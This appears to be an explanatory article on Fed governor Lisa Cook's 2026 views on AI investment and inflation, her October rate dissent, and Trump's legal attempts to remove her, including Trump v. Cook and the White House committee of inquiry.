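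In the Stanford speech, Cook also changed how she talked about AI and the economy. She still warned that job losses could come first, but she began with inflation, which she said was "clearly moving in the wrong direction". Prices had risen an estimated 3.8 percent in the year to April. The war in Iran had raised gasoline prices, tariffs had raised import prices, and AI investment could add a third shock. Companies had announced more than $1.5 trillion of data center plans but had carried out only a small part of them. Chips and software cost more, wages in specialized construction trades had picked up, and electricity and water prices had each risen about 5 percent in a year. At the time, she still expected inflation to fall without a rate increase.

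The announced plans had reached $2 trillion by 28 September, when Cook spoke at Oakland Tech Week, according to 东方财富网's *美联储库克：AI虽有望带来生产率提升 但短期难遏通胀* (2026). She still expected productivity gains to lower inflation modestly within a few years. But she said, "I do not expect those effects to arrive in time" to offset the inflationary pressure spreading through the economy later that year.

In *Fed's Cook warns AI's inflationary pressure to continue in the near-term*, Irwin (2026) reported that Cook distinguished price increases limited to AI-related goods from those that spread through the economy, which are the ones that should worry the Fed. When spending shifts toward AI, the prices of chips, computers and software rise relative to other prices. That should ease as suppliers catch up, and Cook thought that fighting it with interest rates "could be a mistake", because rates affect the whole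 economy. Price increases spread when data centers outbid hospitals and apartment buildings for electricians, concrete and power, raising their costs too. AI also raises demand indirectly by lifting share prices, which makes shareholders feel richer and spend more.

The distinction between a relative price change and inflation is clear in principle but hard to apply. Chips go into phones and cars, so a shortage that begins in data centers soon affects ordinary shoppers. Rugaber reported that smartphone prices rose in October at the fastest pace on record, which is arguably still a relative price change, though people buying phones experience it as inflation.

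Three days after the Oakland speech, Cook called AI's effect on prices one of her main worries for 2027. Saphir reported that she also questioned the usual advice to ignore supply shocks. Central banks tend to wait out a jump in oil prices because higher interest rates reduce employment without producing more oil. Cook said supply shocks had become more frequent and their effects had lasted surprisingly long, so the best response might now depend on which sectors they hit.

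Economic conditions explain much of the shift from jobs to prices in what Cook said about AI. The Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026) reported that the unemployment rate had fallen to 4.1 percent by July and stayed there in August. Cook saw limited evidence that AI was disrupting the labor market broadly. Inflation had stayed well above target, and the staff attributed part of its rise over the previous year to tariffs, energy, and higher prices for technology goods caused by the AI buildout. Cook's approach to interest rates changed less than her comments on AI. American Banker's *Fed's Cook calls recent inflation numbers 'disappointing'* reported that she had already said in early February that inflation would remain her focus unless the labor market changed unexpectedly.

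### Warsh and the supply shock

Kevin Warsh, who became Fed chair in 2026, had described AI as a positive supply shock, meaning that it lets the economy produce more at the same cost and so grow faster without inflation. If he is right, the Fed could eventually lower rates. Cook agrees that AI will raise productivity but differs from Warsh on timing, because companies pay for data centers years before the gains reach most of the economy.

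The figures for 2026 give each of them some support. Labor productivity had grown about 2.5 percent a year for two years, according to a speech that the Federal Reserve published in July, and average hourly earnings rose 3.1 percent in the year to August. The difference implies that the labor cost of producing a given amount rose only about 0.6 percent a year, which is very low, as one would expect from Warsh's account. But inflation was still 3.4 percent in August. Strong productivity growth was holding labor costs down, while other factors, including tariffs, oil and the demand for chips and power, were pushing prices up by more. It is also unclear how much of the productivity growth came from AI.

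Warsh has since become more cautious. At the Fed's annual conference in Jackson Hole in August, he asked whether and when AI would cause a sustained rise in productivity, but did not offer an answer. In San Francisco on 16 November, he said AI could raise growth well above its long-run average, but warned of widespread job losses and a fall in share prices if the investments disappointed. He did not mention inflation, although many of his colleagues were blaming data centers for rising prices. He has set up a task force on AI, which is due to make recommendations by the end of the year. Its members include the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and Charles Jones, a Stanford growth economist on leave at Anthropic.

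### The October dissent

On 28 October the FOMC voted 10 to 2 to leave rates unchanged. Cook and Beth Hammack, president of the Cleveland Reserve Bank, dissented because they wanted a quarter-point increase. A governor and a Reserve Bank president had not dissented on the same side since 1992, according to Gioino (2026, *For the first time since 1992, a Fed governor and president dissented*). Hammack had been arguing for higher rates, but one former Fed economist called Cook's vote "more surprising". The vote was also awkward for President Trump, who was trying to remove Cook and has often said that governors appointed by Biden block rate cuts for political reasons. Cook had voted for a higher rate than the one favored by Warsh, Trump's choice as chair.

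On 20 November, she explained the vote at the Chilean central bank's annual conference in Santiago. Inflation had exceeded the Fed's target for 67 months and had spread to airfares, furniture, hotels and restaurants, according to 证券时报's *美联储加息，又传新消息* (2026). She argued that the longer inflation stayed high, the more likely firms and households were to expect it and set prices and wages accordingly. If the Fed waited, it might need larger rate increases later, which would do more harm to households and the financial system. She was calmer about jobs than she had been in February. She said history suggested that permanent mass unemployment was unlikely, though demand for coders and simultaneous interpreters had weakened and young people were taking longer to find work.

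Waiting was also reasonable, since Cook was arguing for a precaution against something that had not yet happened. Long-term inflation expectations had stayed stable as of September, and the committee had raised rates only six weeks before the October meeting.

She also said that current rates were too low to restrain investment in AI. This is in some tension with her September speech, where she said the Fed should not aim at particular sectors. The two positions are compatible if her target is total spending, but then other borrowers have to spend less. A technology company that expects enormous profits from a data center will build it whether rates are 4 percent or 4.5, but the same increase may stop a family from buying a house. A rate increase meant to make room for AI investment would therefore mainly reduce housing and other ordinary borrowing, at least until rates were high enough to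 affect the debt that finances the data centers.

Several of her colleagues were moving in the same direction by then. Inflation had accelerated in October, and Waller had argued for a half-point increase in December. According to 杨 (2026), in *美联储理事库克为10月异见投票辩护*, traders considered some increase that month almost certain. Cook did not say in Santiago how large the increase should be.

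## President Trump's attempts to remove Cook, August 2025 to December 2026

Under the Federal Reserve Act, a governor serves for 14 years "unless sooner removed for cause by the President". Congress included that condition in the original Act of 1913, dropped it by accident in 1933 and restored it in 1935, but never defined "cause". No president had tried to fire a governor before Cook, so no court had ruled on what counted as cause for removing one.

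Congress protected governors because a president often has a reason to want lower interest rates than the economy needs. A rate cut can increase spending and hiring before an election, while the inflation it causes may not arrive until afterwards. If presidents could fire governors who refused to cut rates, investors would expect more inflation and charge more to lend, even if no governor gave in. In the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026), Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the Fed therefore needs to be independent and appear so. He quoted Alexander Hamilton, who warned in 1790 that mere "suspicion" of political control would ruin a national bank's credit.

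For months, Trump had attacked the Fed for not cutting rates quickly enough. In late 2025, replacing Cook would have given him a fourth appointee on the seven-member board.

### The mortgage allegations

On 20 August 2025 William Pulte, director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), posted a letter on social media asking the Justice Department to consider prosecuting Cook. The agency regulates the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. In the letter, FHFA's *Criminal Referral* (2025), Pulte alleged that Cook had claimed two homes as her main residence in 2021, the year before she joined the Fed. On 18 June 2021 she borrowed $203,000 from a credit union against a property in Ann Arbor, Michigan. Two weeks later she borrowed $540,000 from another credit union for a condominium in Atlanta. According to Pulte, she promised each lender that she would move in within 60 days and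 live there for a year.

Lenders usually charge lower interest on a loan for a main home because borrowers in financial trouble are more likely to keep paying it. Pulte said rates on second homes are usually 0.25 to 0.5 percentage points higher. On the Atlanta loan, that would be roughly $1,350 to $2,700 in extra interest in the first year. He showed that Cook could have received a lower rate, but not that she did.

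Pulte also pointed out that someone had listed the Atlanta condominium for rent in September 2022, and that Cook had disclosed no rental income from it. The listing is weak evidence because it appeared 14 months after the loan, when the promised year of residence would have ended. Cook may have disclosed no rental income simply because nobody rented the condominium.

Cook denies committing fraud. In November 2025 her lawyer, Abbe Lowell, wrote to Attorney General Pam Bondi that the case rested largely on "one stray reference" in a 2021 document, and that Cook had described her homes truthfully and more specifically elsewhere (PBS News, *In letter to Bondi, Fed's Lisa Cook says mortgage fraud allegations against*). Lowell accused Pulte of "cherry-picking" from the paperwork (Banking Dive).

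The best evidence for Cook is a loan estimate, a lender's summary of expected terms before a loan becomes final. The UnPopulist's *Trump's Federal Housing Finance Chief Abused His Office*, an opinion article that sides with her, cites a Reuters report that the estimate showed she had declared the Atlanta condominium a "vacation home". If she told the lender that, it is hard to see how she meant to deceive it. But Pulte says the later mortgage agreement listed the condominium as her primary residence, so the two documents appear to conflict. In August 2026 her lawyers described the problem as an "inadvertent error", according to the Washington Examiner's *Fed governor Lisa Cook defends herself against mortgage fraud allegations*.

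A false statement to a lender is a federal crime only if the borrower knew it was false. The conflicting documents do not show what Cook knew. The Supreme Court did not have the mortgage documents when it ruled.

The Justice Department had opened a criminal investigation by early September 2025, after two referrals from Pulte, according to Inman's *DOJ Opens Criminal Investigation into Fed Governor Lisa Cook* (2025). Prosecutors had filed no charges by mid-October 2026, according to ABC News' *Lawyers for Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook say White House hearing set up* (2026).

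### The first firing and the lower courts

Less than half an hour after Pulte posted his letter, Trump wrote on social media, "Cook must resign, now!!!" On 25 August he announced that he was firing her, effective immediately. He wrote to Cook that there was "reason to believe" she had made false statements to get a mortgage. He argued that even if she had not lied, her negligence made her unfit to regulate banks.

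Cook sued three days later. On 9 September Judge Jia Cobb, of the federal district court in Washington, issued a preliminary injunction requiring the Board and Jerome Powell, then its chair, to let Cook keep working while the case continued. Cobb gave two reasons. She interpreted "cause" to cover only conduct in office, which excluded the 2021 mortgages. She also held that the Constitution's Due Process Clause, which bars the government from taking someone's property without a fair procedure, entitled Cook to notice and a hearing.

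On 15 September the appeals court voted two to one against suspending Cobb's order. The majority relied only on the due process argument. The dissenter, Judge Gregory Katsas, thought that Cook had no property right in her office. He also called fraud "an excellent reason for removal".

The government then asked the Supreme Court for a stay, which would have suspended Cobb's order and removed Cook while the case continued. The justices left her in office and heard argument on 21 January 2026. Powell attended, and even some conservative justices sounded skeptical of the firing, according to States Newsroom. On 29 June the Court refused the stay by five votes to four.

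### Roberts's answers to the government

Roberts wrote for himself and Justices Sotomayor, Kagan, Kavanaugh and Jackson. To get a stay, the government had to show that it would probably win the case. It made three main arguments, and a fourth in case those failed.

The government's broadest argument was that courts could not review a president's finding of cause. Roberts agreed that only the president can decide to remove a governor, short of impeachment by Congress, but did not agree that he can do so for any reason. The government had already admitted that a court could intervene if a president gave no cause. Roberts reasoned that a judge cannot tell whether a president has given a cause without deciding what "cause" means.

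The government also argued that almost any concern about a governor's "conduct, ability, fitness, or competence" would count as cause, except a policy disagreement. A president who disliked a governor's votes could then look for some other fault. Roberts instead required "a substantial threshold". Whether conduct meets it depends partly on how serious it was and how closely it relates to the job. He wanted courts to ask whether the conduct makes the governor unfit or whether the president just wants someone "more congenial".

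But Roberts also rejected Cook's definition. She had argued that cause meant poor performance in office or ineligibility to hold it, so private conduct before she joined the Fed could never count as cause. Cobb had ruled for her for much the same reason. Cook kept her job but probably lost her simplest defense. If the case returns to the courts, she will have to argue about what she did in 2021 and how much it matters.

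The government's third argument was that a court could award a wrongly fired governor back pay but could not keep her in office during the lawsuit. Roberts replied that judges had long protected officials in their posts while another court decided who was entitled to the office. Otherwise, a president could fire a governor for an absurd reason and keep her out while the case lasted.

As a last resort, the government argued that Trump's social media post had given Cook notice and a chance to respond. Roberts pointed out that the post neither explained the charge clearly nor invited a reply. He wrote that the president had to at least explain the evidence, give her some way to respond and set a deadline.

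Cook won because she had received none of these. Congress did not mention notice or a hearing in the for-cause clause, so Roberts relied on Supreme Court decisions from 1901 and 1903. In both, the Court had written that "notice and hearing are essential" before removing an official with a fixed term. He presumed that Congress knew this rule when it gave governors fixed terms in 1913. A governor has no right to a trial or a meeting with the president, though, and a chance to reply in writing may be enough.

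The Court ruled narrowly, keeping Cook in office during the litigation because Trump had not given her notice and a chance to respond. It did not decide whether she had committed fraud, or whether the conduct Trump alleged would be cause to remove her. Roberts relied on the Federal Reserve Act and wrote that the Court did not need to address Cook's constitutional claim, so Wikipedia is wrong to say the firing was ruled "unconstitutional". Roberts added in a footnote that Trump was free to try again.

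Trump said the case had gone back to the lower courts on a "strictly procedural basis" and promised to act immediately, according to Marianas Variety's *Supreme Court rejects Trump bid to fire Fed’s Cook*. He did lose on procedural grounds, but a second attempt to remove Cook will also have to meet Roberts's standard for cause, and a court can review whether it does.

### The dissents

Justice Clarence Thomas would have let the firing stand. He thought that apparent mortgage fraud by someone who regulates banks was obviously cause for removal. He also listed many laws in which Congress had expressly required notice and a hearing, and argued that it had deliberately left out that requirement here. Thomas added that in both of the old cases Roberts cited, the official was fired without a hearing and still lost. Roberts answered that those officials lost because neither had a fixed term. His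 answer is fair, but the majority's rule still rests on one sentence that the Court wrote in 1901 and repeated in 1903.

Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, objected mainly to how the Court had handled the case. He would have issued a short ruling in the fall of 2025 on the two issues Cobb had decided, and thought she had got both wrong. Instead, the lower courts had waited nine months while the Supreme Court considered questions nobody had yet developed properly.

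Justice Amy Coney Barrett agreed that the majority had decided too much, and also saw a problem with Cobb's order. Cobb had barred the Board from removing Cook on "the grounds stated" in Trump's letter of 25 August. Barrett read this as preventing Trump from firing Cook for the alleged mortgage fraud even after a full hearing. The majority read the order as blocking only the firing announced in that letter. Barrett's reading fits Cobb's wording better, but the majority's is binding, so Cook will probably need a new court order to stay in office if Trump fires her again.

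### Trump v. Slaughter

On the same day, the Court gave Trump much more power over other independent agencies. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, it ruled that he could fire Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, notes that Roberts wrote the main opinion in both cases. Mueller (2026), in *Supreme Court says Trump can’t fire Fed governor*, reported that the vote in *Slaughter* was six to three and that the ruling overturned *Humphrey's Executor*, the precedent that had let Congress require cause for such firings.

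The two rulings are difficult to reconcile. Under *Slaughter*, officials who enforce federal law against private parties exercise the president's power, so he must be able to fire them at will. The Fed's governors also enforce federal law against private parties when they fine banks or ban people from working in them. Roberts made an exception for the Fed on historical grounds. He saw it as the successor to the national banks that Congress created in 1791 and 1816, which were largely independent of the president. Thomas objected that those banks neither regulated other banks nor officially set monetary policy. Barrett asked how history could support both a rule without exceptions and an exception to it.

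Justice Brett Kavanaugh gave a more practical reason for settling the matter. He wrote that after *Slaughter*, people would wonder whether a president could fire several governors at once, and that even temporary doubt could cause economic turmoil. That is a strong argument for an independent central bank, but it does not explain why the Constitution would treat the Fed differently.

The government had not challenged the for-cause clause, so the parties did not argue about whether it was constitutional. Roberts addressed the question because Thomas had raised it, and five justices have now said that Congress may protect governors this way. Roberts also suggested that upholding the Fed as it stands did not mean Congress could give it new regulatory powers with little connection to monetary policy.

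### The committee of inquiry

Trump began his second attempt in August 2026. This time the White House notified Cook that he might fire her and set a deadline for her response. Her lawyers replied just before the deadline and denied that she had knowingly committed fraud.

On 9 October Trump announced a "committee of inquiry" to investigate the allegations (Rugaber, 2026, *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve’s Lisa Cook*). He set it up through a memorandum, *Establishment of a Committee of Inquiry to Investigate Allegations of False Statements* (White House, 2026). The committee will recommend whether there is cause to fire Cook. Its members are Kevin Hassett, Trump's top economic adviser; Andrea Lucas, chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission; and Keith Sonderling, Trump's choice for labor secretary.

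The memorandum set a White House hearing for 5 November that Cook "shall" attend, according to PBS News' *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook* (2026). A later Associated Press report gave the date as 6 November, but Cook's lawyers also used 5 November in their reply to the White House.

The White House presents the committee as a way to meet the Supreme Court's conditions. In form, it offers more than the Court required, because Cook has been offered a hearing and Roberts wrote that a written exchange could be enough. The committee's name also has a precedent in his opinion. As an example of a more formal process than the law demands, he mentioned a "committee of inquiry" that President William Howard Taft convened to assess whether he had cause to fire two members of a customs board.

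In a letter of 13 October, Lowell called the committee "demonstrably biased" because Hassett had already said that Trump had cause to fire Cook. He also complained that the White House had mentioned further allegations without specifying them, and had not made clear when it would disclose any new evidence. He added that Cook had official meetings in Europe in early November and could not appear until after the FOMC meeting of 8 and 9 December.

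The complaint about evidence has the stronger legal basis, because Roberts listed an explanation of the evidence among the minimum requirements but did not require a neutral panel. The decision belongs to the president, who had already made up his mind once. Hassett's earlier statement would matter more if Cook later argued that the mortgage allegations were a pretext for replacing her. Earlier in 2026, the Justice Department tried to investigate Powell over his testimony about a building renovation, but dropped the effort after a judge threw out its subpoenas. That attempt might also matter to a pretext argument. Trump has a motive to replace Cook because he wants lower interest rates, but she could still have done what Pulte alleges.

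The committee moved the hearing to 14 December, according to EconoTimes' *Lisa Cook Declines Dec. 14 Hearing in White House Removal Inquiry* (2026). On 6 November, lawyers for Cook and the Justice Department jointly asked the judge to pause the lawsuit, according to Raw Story's *Trump sics ‘committee of inquiry’ on Lisa Cook* (2026).

On 17 November Cook declined to attend the White House hearing. In a letter to the White House counsel, William Scharf, Lowell wrote that she had no legal duty to take part in an unfair hearing, and that her duty to the Fed required her to refuse. He called the panel "a façade designed to obscure a predetermined decision", according to ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026). Lowell said she should appear only after the panel had dealt with the concerns about its fairness.

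Staying away from the hearing is risky for Cook because, if Trump then fires her, the government can tell a judge that she turned down her chance to respond. The committee warned her on 3 November that it might "draw adverse inferences" from her absence, and Trump officials have threatened to go ahead without her. Her written reply in August offers some protection, since she can show that she answered the charges she knew about. But it could also help the government, because if the August notice explained the evidence properly, that exchange may already have given her all the process that Roberts required.
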